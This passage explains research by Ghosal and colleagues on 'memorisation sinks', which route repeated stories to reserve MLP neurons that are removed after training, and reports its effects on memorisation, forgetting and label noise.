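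The proposed solution, memorisation sinks, keeps 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer active for all text and puts the other 30% in a reserve. Each story has an identification number that switches on the same 30% or so of the reserve neurons every time the story appears, while the rest of the reserve stays off. The shared neurons can still learn general patterns from all text, and the reserve neurons that a particular story uses receive fewer updates from unrelated text.

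After training, Ghosal and colleagues removed the whole reserve. The model still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, but its loss on the repeated stories rose to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on ordinary web text, and removing the reserve from these closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Much of the memorised text may therefore have remained in the shared neurons, even though the design encouraged the model to store it in the reserve.

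To measure the harm from sharing neurons more directly, Ghosal and colleagues showed a model one story every 40 training steps. In ordinary training, the model repeatedly learned the story and partly forgot it before seeing it again. With the reserve, these swings were smaller and the loss on the story stayed lower. Separation worked much less well when each story switched on 70% of the reserve instead of 30%, probably because too many other stories were changing the same neurons.

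Even here, each reserve neuron is used for about 30% of all the stories, and only the combination of neurons is unique to each story. That was enough to reduce forgetting, so protecting an item from interference doesn't require a dedicated neuron.

Applying the method to facts would be difficult, because someone has to label in advance which pieces of text belong together. The method still worked when 10% of the repeated stories' identification numbers were wrong, but not when half were. Three pages that state Varnholt's birthplace in different words would need the same label for that fact, and each page would need other labels for its other facts. Ghosal and colleagues suggest labelling text by topic instead, which is close to what Pouransari and colleagues later did with their clusters.
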